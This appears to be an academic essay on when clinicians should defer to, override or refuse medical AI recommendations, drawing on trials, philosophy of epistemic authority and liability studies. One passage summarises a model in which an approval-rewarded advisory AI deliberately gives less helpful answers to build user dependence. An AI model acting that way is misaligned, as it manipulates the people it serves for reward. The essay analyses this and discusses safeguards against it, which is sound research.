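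Other professionals have also given good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's group at Harvard. On a common measure of accuracy, the AI model did better than 78% of the radiologists at reading chest X-rays, yet showing them its output didn't improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar calls this "automation neglect". Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It missed fewer cases than the dispatchers did and was faster. But dispatchers who received its alerts and could ignore them didn't recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without alerts. Nobody has studied why. The dispatchers weren't necessarily being stubborn,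 because the system also raised relatively many false alarms, and sending an ambulance needlessly may delay help for someone else.

This evidence supports deference, at least on written cases and some images, but there is less evidence from ordinary care. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues compared an AI model with physicians on cases that included 76 emergency patients. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model's diagnosis at triage was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model worked from the hospital's actual, messy records. The model was o1-preview, as Narang notes in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, and developers have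 released much stronger ones since. But the study tested reasoning from text only, and Brodeur and colleagues want trials that follow patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports one such trial, in which 103 clinical officers in Kenya treated 9,691 patients with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After statistical adjustment, the result slightly favoured the assisted group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that better advice could not have lowered the rate by much.

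The strongest results in routine care come from narrow visual tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial with over 100,000 women. Readers with AI support did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. Sánchez contrasts this with open-ended diagnosis, where he counts only one randomized trial, the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. He overlooks the two later trials in the table.

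Reviews report more mixed results. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025) found that professionals were more accurate than the models in 20 of 30 studies. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another review in which models did better in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did better less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of these studies used models that are now obsolete, so the totals are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of realism is harder to dismiss, because a newer model still depends on what someone has typed into the record.

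Clinicians did better with AI than without it in 76 of the 87 comparisons in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026). A clinician and an AI system together less often do better than both the clinician alone and the system alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis in which Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies and found such gains less often than expected. Professionals evidently gain from a good system, but they don't often identify the cases in which they know better.

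### Epistemic authority and preemption

In philosophy, an epistemic authority is a source so much better placed on a question that one has reason to give its view special weight. Authority in this sense depends on who is deferring, so a family doctor may be an authority on rashes for her patients but not for a dermatologist. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition by Christoph Jäger that also ties authority to a subject, a time and a goal. A system could therefore be an authority on whether a patient will be readmitted without being one on whether she should go home.

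Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) gives a strict account of this special weight. She draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asked what it means to accept a practical authority. When two people take a quarrel to an arbitrator, his ruling is supposed to replace the reasons they were quarrelling about, rather than be added to them. Zagzebski holds that when an authority tells me something, its view should likewise replace my own reasons for and against believing it, which philosophers call *preemption*. I can still remember my reasons, but they no longer count towards what I should believe.

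The main support for preemption is the *track-record argument*, which generalizes the argument about the 100 patients. Deferring only some of the time also lowers accuracy. If the doctor settles the 26 disagreements by tossing a coin, she gets about 13 of them right instead of 18, so her total falls from 90 to 85. Weighing her own reasons against the system's output is better than tossing a coin only if those reasons help her tell good overrides from bad ones.

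Rico Hauswald extended the idea of epistemic authority to AI in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). He defends the view that authority depends on being in a better position to provide reliable information, a condition that a system can meet without having beliefs or meaning to tell anyone anything. Eryol (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making*, warns against treating a system as an authority just because it is highly accurate. A ranked list of diagnoses can become the starting point for a vet's reasoning without anyone having decided that it should. Eryol therefore suggests that vets write their own list before they look at the system's. He presents the danger as theoretical and still in need of testing.

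Lange accepts that some systems can be authorities but rejects preemption for them. His most convincing objection, which concerns accuracy, is that an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, even though its good record tempts users to assume it has. He also argues that people can often spot a bad human authority by hesitation or incoherence, and that AI outputs lack such signs. Finally, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons for an unexplained output gets no reasons in return. She loses understanding, but a defender of the track-record argument can answer that most patients care more about getting the right diagnosis than about whether their doctor understands it.

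Lange's alternative is a *total-evidence view*, on which the output is one weighty reason that the user combines with her own. In practice she should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference under any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
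- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't take into account.

This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and her own reasons make no difference to the outcome. Preemption can also be conditional. Lange cites Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend a version in which evidence about the source can cancel its authority. The two sides mainly need to settle what happens under the fourth condition, when the user has information that the system lacks.

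### Using the four conditions at the bedside

The ward doctor with the green discharge panel has a few minutes to decide about her 79-year-old patient. She probably can't tell whether the system was validated for patients like this one, because the screen doesn't show whom the developer tested it on.

She also can't get evidence of recurring errors, because she sees only a small share of the hospital's discharges, and a patient who goes home too early may come back when another doctor is on duty. The hospital could find recurring errors by comparing predictions with outcomes for thousands of patients. An institution is therefore better able to check both conditions. It can do so before anyone starts a shift and tell the staff when the panel doesn't apply.

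A ward doctor can ask a colleague for a view, but Lange's third condition requires someone about as reliable as the system. No colleague's disagreement meets that condition if the system is more accurate than every doctor on the ward. If the system is only as accurate as a good doctor, the ward doctor may meet the condition herself, and she is then entitled to reconsider every time she disagrees with the system.

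The doctor is best placed to apply the fourth condition because she has seen the patient. But the condition is too easy to meet, because the system could plausibly have missed almost anything she observes at the bedside. If she declined to defer each time, she would again be overriding the system on instinct. She needs to know what went into the score and how much her own finding should change it. Lange concedes that few current systems meet his requirements for authority, though he thinks some narrow imaging systems come close.

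### How much one new finding should count

An example with invented numbers shows what combining the evidence involves. Suppose that 1,000 people come to an emergency department after falling on a wrist, and 100 of them have a fracture. The probability of a fracture before any test, called the prior, is 10%. An AI system reads the X-rays and flags 90 of the 100 fractures, but also 90 of the 900 wrists without one. A flag is thus nine times as common among people with a fracture (90%) as among people without one (10%). This is its *likelihood ratio*, and it tells the clinician how to change the odds:

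$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The old odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Counting gives the same result, because 90 of the 180 people with a flag have a fracture.

The clinician then presses on the bone, and the patient feels no pain. The system had only the X-ray, not this finding. Suppose that 10% of people with a fracture and 90% of people without one feel no pain, a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Real examinations are seldom this informative. Among the flagged patients, 9 of the 90 with a fracture and 81 of the 90 without one feel no pain. The probability of a fracture is therefore 9 in 90, which brings it back to 10%.

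Strict preemption would have left the clinician at 50%, but she would also be wrong to ignore the flag. The painless examination alone would have lowered the probability from 10% to about 1%. The flag raises it back to 10%, which may well justify another X-ray. A sensible defender of preemption can accept this result, since the system was never an authority on a finding it wasn't given.

Suppose a nurse had already recorded the painless examination and the system used it together with the X-ray. If the combined output again has a likelihood ratio of 9, the X-ray alone must have had a ratio of 81, because 81 × 1/9 = 9. The resulting 50% already includes the examination. If the clinician multiplies the odds by 1/9 again, she counts the same finding twice and arrives at 10%, although half the people in this group have a broken wrist. The ward doctor could make the same mistake with the 6% if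 the model had already used a walking test.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that a painless examination is equally common whether or not the system raised a flag, both among people with a fracture and among people without one. This assumption can fail even if the system never received the examination finding. Suppose the system tends to flag swollen wrists, and swollen wrists hurt even when nothing is broken. Then perhaps only 45 of the 90 people with a false flag feel no pain. The probability of a fracture is now 9 in 54, or about 17%, and a clinician who multiplied the ratios would have underestimated it.

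A ratio of 9 is plausible for a system. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) discuss a hypothetical pneumonia classifier that flags 95% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, a ratio of 9.5. They stress that such figures can't give a doctor certainty about an individual patient. But doctors rarely have certainty from any source, and a good probability is often enough to decide on the next test.

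The likelihood ratio for the clinician's own finding is harder to estimate, because nobody has measured how much more often patients who "look wrong" to this particular doctor turn out to be ill. If the true ratio for the painless wrist were 1/2, the probability would fall only from 50% to 33%. A clinician who overrates her own findings will override the system too often, even if she never counts a finding twice.

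### When the clinician and the system disagree

In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed that a second physician should give an opinion if a diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Kempt and Nagel reasoned that two physicians can explain their views to each other and share responsibility for the decision, which a physician and an AI system can't do.

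The rule can do better than deference even if neither physician is as accurate as the system. In the example of the 100 patients, a second physician would see the 26 disputed cases. If she is right about 80% of them and the hospital follows her answer, it gets about 21 right, compared with 18 if it always follows the system. But disputed cases may be harder than average, and colleagues with the same training may make the same mistakes. If she is right about fewer than 18 of the 26, the hospital would do better to defer to the system.

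Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, which some patients don't have, and that the second physician may add a third view. The rule also leaves every agreement unexamined. In the example, the doctor and the system are both wrong about two patients, and because they agree, the errors go unnoticed. Pozzi and colleagues cite work that calls this "false confirmation", because the matching output makes the clinician surer of her mistake.

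They propose asking what kind of disagreement it is. In their invented case, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The disagreement may be about *evidence*, since Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and the system may have little more than the scan. It may be about the *weight given to each risk*, since the system's recommendation guards against the clot and Dr Parker is guarding against a bleed. Or it may be about *values*, because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and cares about more than the average outcome.

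The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A doctor can settle a dispute about evidence by collecting more of it, but she can't learn from another scan how much the patient minds the risk of bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which they consider a better-informed decision. It may be, but a compromise isn't necessarily safer than either option, since a short course still carries some risk of bleeding and may protect less well against the clot. They also assume that the system performs about as well as clinicians do, so the case doesn't show what Dr Parker should do if the system is clearly better. Because they reject a standard protocol for all disagreements, they give her good questions to consider but don't tell her what to do if time is short.

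Much of the philosophy of disagreement concerns *epistemic peers*, people with roughly the same evidence and roughly equal ability to judge it. When a peer disagrees with me, I usually have some reason to be less confident. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that this idea carries over to AI, because criteria such as intelligence and freedom from bias don't fit software well. But a reliable system's output is evidence whether or not the system is a peer, just as a doctor takes a surprising blood test result seriously without considering the laboratory machine a peer.

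A peer is also someone a professional can argue with, and a risk score can't answer an objection or withdraw a claim. A conversational system can give reasons on request, but they may not be what produced its answer, and it may change that answer for the wrong reason. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the physician's view, but they found signs in the transcripts that the physician's answers had influenced its supposedly independent analysis. A second opinion influenced by the first is weaker evidence than it appears to be. A system that can't justify its output is therefore not a peer in the full sense, but its output may still deserve more weight than a peer's opinion.

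### What a better system would still leave to people

Some reasons for keeping human judgment depend on the system's present weaknesses. Doctors catch its mistakes, notice things it has no data on and deal better with unusual patients. These reasons weaken as systems make fewer mistakes and receive more data. Lange counts it as an advantage that his view supports human control on epistemic grounds, without appealing to moral values, but this support shrinks as reasons not to defer to the system become rarer. For some narrow tasks, it may already be very weak. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease.

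Someone would still have to choose the ends even if the system were perfectly accurate. As in Yao's thought experiment, knowing the exact chances that Dr Parker's patient will have a clot or a bleed wouldn't determine which risk he should take. This is a reason for the patient to have a say, with the doctor's help, but it doesn't entitle the doctor to replace the system's better estimate of the bleeding risk with her own.

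Someone must also remain answerable when a professional defers to the system. A patient who suffers a bleed can reasonably ask why she received the drug, and that person has to be able to explain why and put right what went wrong. They don't need to have made a better prediction than the system at the time.

People also have to detect when the system fails. The case for deference rests on the system's track record, and last year's record may not hold after the hospital changes its equipment or begins to treat different patients. If doctors always adopt the system's diagnosis and the hospital logs it as correct, the next audit will compare the system with itself. Outcomes such as readmissions provide an independent check, but they arrive late and are available only for some decisions.

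This last reason requires less human judgment than its supporters often suppose. A hospital could ask its doctors to record their own view of every twentieth patient before they open the panel, and later compare both with what happened. The doctors would still see the panel before they decided, so the check needn't make their decisions less accurate. But it would work only while the hospital had doctors able to assess a patient without the panel.

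## Refusing: when a right to override can be used

A professional who has good reason to depart from an AI system must also be able to do so. Refusing means preventing the system's output from settling a judgment, or from influencing it at all. The ward doctor *overrides* the system when she acts against one output and keeps her patient in for the night. She *declines to use* it when she stops opening the panel for any patient, perhaps because she has heard that the developer tested it mostly on younger people. The patient *refuses AI involvement* if she asks the doctor to decide without the software.

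A doctor can override an AI recommendation for a reason about one patient, but to decline a whole system she needs a reason about the system. A single doctor seldom has the evidence for that, or the authority to drop something the hospital has bought. A patient can refuse an operation without giving a reason, but it is less obvious that she can refuse her doctor's use of software, since the software isn't applied to her body.

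Clinicians seem to like tools that leave them free to decline. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of mock alerts to 11 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta, and ten of them preferred alerts that a clinician has to opt into. The alerts in each pair also differed in other ways, so the wording may explain some of that preference. Of the 57 clinicians who answered a survey, 75% would trust AI advice about a stable ward patient, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one. Clinicians may therefore want to refuse AI advice most often when treating critically ill patients, when they have the least time to do so.

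### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Recent medical papers repeatedly list four conditions: epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. The list comes from *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. (A *human in the loop* is a person who reviews an output before it takes effect.) Duke Health's *Comment*, a summary from one of the institutions behind the paper, says more plainly that clinicians need to understand the system, have time to consider its recommendations, be allowed to disagree and be able to change what happens next.

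The ward doctor has *epistemic capacity* if she can find out what went into the 6% score. Seeing the patient struggle to get out of a chair isn't enough, because the score may already include a walking test. *Cognitive space* is the time and attention to think this through, and with eleven more patients to see, she has little of either. Hospital policy gives her *decisional authority*, but she loses it when the bed manager reverses her decision.

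*Intervention effectiveness* is whether an override changes what happens, and it is easy to confuse with the authority to override. Suppose the green panel also books the patient's transport and releases her bed. If the doctor types her reason for overriding but the transport booking and bed release still stand, she has used her authority and the patient still goes home at two o'clock.

An earlier list, from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), covers AI oversight in general. It requires the overseer to have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power combines authority with effectiveness, which rules out what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Self-control includes staying attentive, which is hard in a job so dull that most people's minds would wander. The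 medical list has no counterpart to fitting intentions, but they matter because a doctor with plenty of knowledge, time and power won't protect this patient if she mainly wants to empty her beds before the weekend.

Both lists are arguments about what oversight requires, and neither reports a test. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites the medical list with approval but also says there is little evidence so far that governance processes reduce harm to patients.

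### Oversight asymmetry

A reviewer can meet all four conditions for one task and fail them for another. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, therefore compare each duty to check with the means of the person who has it. Oversight asymmetry exists when a practitioner has to verify and correct an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so effectively. They diagnose it by looking at who is responsible, how much work the checking takes, what records and context the reviewer can reach, how much time she has, and whether anything happens when she finds a problem. One serious shortfall is enough to create an asymmetry. But there is none if the responsibility is heavy and the checking is manageable, or if a nurse without the final say can quickly reach someone who has it.

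The ward doctor may find it easy to check a drafted note of a conversation she has just had, but hard to check a drafted discharge summary that covers three days before she came on duty. Checking also takes time, which is the resource an institution can most easily take back. Suppose the draft saves her ten minutes of writing but takes six minutes to check. If the hospital fills all ten minutes with more patients, she is six minutes short on every summary. She will probably skimp on the checking, because the patients are in front of her and nobody sees the checking.

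Little evidence supports the concept so far. Atiku and colleagues analysed 64 public Reddit threads in which nurses and other professionals discussed discharge, documentation and responsibility. Four main threads concerned AI documentation, and only two contained predictions about AI consistent with saved time turning into extra work. Nobody in the study observed an AI system helping to discharge a patient. But the threads do describe shared oversight that worked because staff could escalate a problem, which suggests that a hospital can prevent some asymmetries without making every reviewer an expert.

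### How often staff depart from a score

Some public agencies record how often their staff override a system, and the rates are very low. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic abuse will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire and the software assigns a risk level, which the officer may raise but not lower. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish research group, officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. RisCanvi scores the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, reported in 2021 that prison staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases. From 2014 until 2019, Poland sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change a person's profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures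 published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

These staff may have been rubber-stamping, but the override rate can't establish that. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The staff override 50 recommendations.

| Recommendations that staff override | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
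|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 30 wrong ones and 20 right ones | 30 | 20 | 960 |
| 50 picked at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 905 |
| 50 right ones | 0 | 50 | 900 |

The logged override rate is 5% in every row. With no overrides, 950 decisions would be correct, more than in either of the last two rows. A hospital could therefore make its patients worse off by setting its doctors a target override rate of 5%, or by trying to push the rate down to zero.

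The recorded override rate can also miss disagreement. An officer who expects the software to set the risk level too low can answer a question on the form differently to raise it, and the log will record the result as agreement. Outcomes don't show whether the officer was right, since a woman who gets police protection and isn't attacked may have been safe without it.

A more informative figure starts with recommendations that someone has judged independently. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers examined 1,469 consultations and found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final records and 48, or 42%, did not. This doesn't show that clinicians spotted the 48, since they may not have read some of them. But unlike an ordinary override rate, the 42% covers only cases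 where refusal was needed.

### What it costs to refuse

The ward doctor can accept the recommendation with one click, but to refuse it she has to write a reason and perhaps argue with the bed manager, and the refusal adds one to her monthly count. These burdens fall on her while the patient gets most of the benefit, so she may accept a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong. Something similar seems to have happened in Poland. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that job-centre staff had too little time to go into the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and also believed the process was objective.

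Some deterrents to overriding are worth keeping. Having to write a reason may stop a tired doctor from overriding on impulse, and in the kidney trial clinicians lost more accuracy by keeping their own wrong diagnoses than by accepting wrong suggestions. The monthly count is harder to defend because it discourages good and bad overrides equally.

Overriding is often harder for nurses, since many need someone else's permission. The Associated Press reported in 2025 on Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. The hospital's computer flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid straight away. Hart found that the patient was on dialysis, which made that much fluid dangerous. His supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slow infusion only because a doctor nearby stepped in.

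Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2023) describes a similar case in California. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse, got a sepsis alert that she believed was false, because leukaemia can produce the same high white-cell count. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew the blood, which exposed the patient to some risk of infection. Beebe had the knowledge to refuse, but not the authority to do so alone or the freedom to make an occasional mistake.

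Bannon also reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those, roughly two thirds could not override it or needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns against such tools, and its respondents may not be typical. The two cases also reached the press because the nurses believed the alerts were mistaken. An alert that correctly detected an infection despite a nurse's objections would make a less attractive story. Still, the two cases show how an institution can turn advice into an order without changing the software.

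### Who gets the blame in court

A doctor may also expect a lawsuit to cost more if she has rejected an AI system's advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who chose a drug dose after an AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give the unusual dose, and providing standard care instead, gave the doctor no similar protection.

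In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 American adults act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 50% sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed it, compared with 73% when the system had flagged it. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. The radiologist fared better when the jurors also learned how often the system raised false alarms.

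These results would make a cautious doctor hesitate to refuse. But both experiments begin with a patient who has been harmed. Nobody sues over a correct override, so juries never see the refusals that spared someone a needless operation, and the doctor gets no credit for them. The participants also read short summaries and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses on the standard of care and must reach a verdict together.

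Doctors' beliefs about the law probably affect their behaviour at least as much as what jurors would do. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about an imaginary tool that recommends drugs and doses. The title comes from a physician who said that, as the prescriber, they would be fully responsible whatever the tool recommended. Another had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor followed a colleague's advice instead of published guidelines and was liable for the harm. That physician expected the law to treat advice from software the same way.

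The physicians were also afraid of clicking the tool's buttons. Existing record systems make them click to confirm that they have read certain drug warnings, and those clicks count as evidence that they accepted responsibility. They didn't know whether opening an AI explanation or ticking a box to report an error would count in the same way. One said they would email the medical director to ask for a repair instead of using the feedback feature. Others would call a specialist about a difficult case and record the conversation, even if they already agreed with the tool.

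For these physicians, then, a refusal is fairly safe when it matches a guideline, a hospital policy or a colleague's documented opinion. Refusing because a patient looks wrong is risky, since the doctor has nothing to cite, yet this may be exactly when the doctor knows something the system doesn't. Mansi and colleagues interviewed a small group about a hypothetical tool, so the interviews can't show how often such fears stop anyone from refusing.

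### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, adapted the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light on the control panel went off when the system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators believed it had closed and acted accordingly. Many people later blamed the accident on operator error, although the panel had misled the operators about the valve's position, which they needed to know.

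On the ward, the log makes the doctor the easiest person to blame whatever she does. If she overrides the panel and the patient catches an infection in hospital, the record shows that she ignored the system. If she accepts it and the patient falls at home, the record shows that she approved the discharge. Neither record shows that she had eleven other patients or that she lacked information about what went into the score.

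A doctor who knew what the score covered, had ten quiet minutes and still clicked through without looking is not a crumple zone, because she deserves some of the blame. Sterz and colleagues tie moral responsibility to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which helps distinguish her from an operator who is blamed unfairly. The less of these a hospital gives its doctor, the weaker its case for holding her responsible.

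Some writers want to rely less on individual clinicians. The law professor Nicholson Price argues, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), that oversight of medical AI depends too much on clinicians reviewing every recommendation. A Viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), calls the human in the loop "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians' working constraints prevent them from questioning outputs properly. It seems right that whoever buys, configures and staffs a system should be responsible for more of what the system does. But a hospital that is liable for every bad override may permit fewer of them, which would leave its doctors safer from lawsuits but less able to refuse the system's recommendations.

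### When free advice gains control

The refusals discussed so far are single events, but Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks what happens over a long relationship with an adviser that can only talk. In his mathematical model, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done without it. Reliance is the probability that they follow the advice. The adviser can send messages that raise reliance, which may fade when those messages stop. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks for directions, finds that they are usually right, stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

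Suppose each message closes 1% of the gap between a person's present reliance and complete reliance, and that reliance doesn't fade. Someone who starts at zero will follow 63% of the advice after 100 messages, even though they were free to ignore it throughout.

In the model, the adviser also has a reason to encourage this, because it is rewarded for the user's approval and users who already rely on it approve more readily. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. In Oberman's numerical example, the adviser loses 0.1 units of approval with its first dependence-building message and then gains 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. These gains add up to about 0.097 over fourteen later rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and to about 0.102 over fifteen, which is more. The adviser's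 best strategy is therefore to be helpful throughout a fifteen-round session but to build some dependence in a sixteen-round session.

A safety check at launch can't prevent this, because the conversation later changes the quantity the check measured. Oberman finds that two safeguards help. A cap on reliance that the conversation can't alter limits how much control the person loses from then on, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence. Neither reverses decisions the person has already made on bad advice.

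The conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- A person who doesn't follow the advice ignores its content completely. A driver told to leave the motorway can't infer that there is a traffic jam and choose a third route.
- The adviser can recommend anything that the person could have done alone.
- Approval rises with reliance. Oberman assumes this and doesn't measure it.
- Control means what a person can guarantee even against the worst possible advice, so they lose some of it by relying on a perfectly benevolent adviser. (Oberman's overall index of loss gives a helpful adviser credit separately.)
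- The person's goals and unaided skills stay the same.

The first assumption leaves out how a good clinician uses advice. In the injured wrist example, the clinician combined the system's flag with her own examination and reached a conclusion that neither supported alone. The last assumption probably makes the model too optimistic, because people who stop navigating tend to get worse at it. Oberman acknowledges that neither safeguard prevents this decline.

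The discharge panel doesn't choose its messages to win the doctor's approval, so the argument about incentives doesn't apply to it. The argument fits a conversational system better if the developer trains it on users' ratings. The simpler point about habit could apply to both. Overrides would become rarer as the doctor's reliance grew, and no one could tell from the log alone whether she had learned to trust a good system or had stopped looking at her patients. Control can provably shift in this way under the model's assumptions, but only observation could establish how far this happens among clinicians.

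### Can a patient refuse the system?

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning, on three grounds. First, physicians help patients form and act on their preferences and values, and AI planning could disrupt that role. Second, AI systems can be biased and opaque. Third, a patient may have rational concerns about AI's long-term effects on health care and society, even if using it would benefit her today.

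Iñigo de Miguel Beriain accepts the right but rejects this defence of it. If a refusal counts because it protects a rational interest, somebody has to decide whether the patient's interest is rational, and that could mean judging her religion or ideology. He would base the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism, so that she needn't justify her refusal. He limits the right where honouring the refusal would make the physician cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, where it would cost too much, and where it would deprive other patients of adequate care.

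His version protects the patient who can't explain her objection, and doctors don't have to examine her beliefs. But autonomy may not cover as much as his argument needs. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, point out that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and their data, but less clear claims over the aids a clinician uses to think. Few people would say that a patient may forbid her doctor to consult a textbook. The paper therefore treats the patient's reasons as relevant again. She has a stronger case if the hospital would send her records to an outside company, or if nobody has tested the model on people like her. Her reasons can also help the doctor accommodate her, without anyone having to judge whether they are rational.

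*Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses Britain's National Health Service, says that patients can legally refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. It is less clear whether they can legally stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse a tissue sample.

In *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. If the only available imaging service uses AI to read its scans, a patient who refuses AI may have to go without a scan. Temsah and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills as they come to depend on AI tools, which would make the alternative riskier for the few patients who still ask for it.

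Temsah and colleagues distinguish a patient's claim to be left out of unwanted AI use from a claim that the institution should provide another pathway. On the ward, the doctor can agree not to open the panel, which requires almost nothing of the hospital. But the bed manager may see the same score on a list of likely discharges, and the pharmacist may use that list to decide whose medicines to prepare first. To keep the patient out of these uses too, the hospital would have to run a separate process for her, with staff who would otherwise be looking after someone else. Temsah and colleagues think patients have a weaker claim to this. They suggest that clinicians ask what exactly the patient objects to, tell her which uses they can avoid, and explain what she may lose.

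Some patients can't make the choice themselves. Yu mentions emergencies, when discussing software could delay treatment, and people with delirium or cognitive impairment. The woman on the ward has asked the same question twice this morning. If she says she wants no computer involved and her daughter wants every available tool, the doctor has to find out whether the woman can make this decision before deciding whose wishes count.

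Many patients may want something more modest than care without AI. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out, but also to dispute and correct an AI recommendation. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2022) argue for a right to a second opinion, which needn't come from a physician. Where specialists are scarce, a second, independently developed system might provide one. That could satisfy a patient who fears the first system made a mistake, but not one who doesn't want software to judge her at all.

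## Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

The ward doctor's right to keep her patient in is of little use if she can't tell when the discharge panel is wrong. Researchers study this by giving clinicians cases with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. In the best studies, clinicians judge some cases alone, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. The unaided cases, which some of the best-known experiments leave out, matter because a doctor who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have given it anyway.

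*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can produce. Clinicians make a *commission error* when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an *omission error* when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a nurse might fail to act on a case of sepsis because the patient's score stayed just below the alert threshold.

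### Mammograms with invented advice

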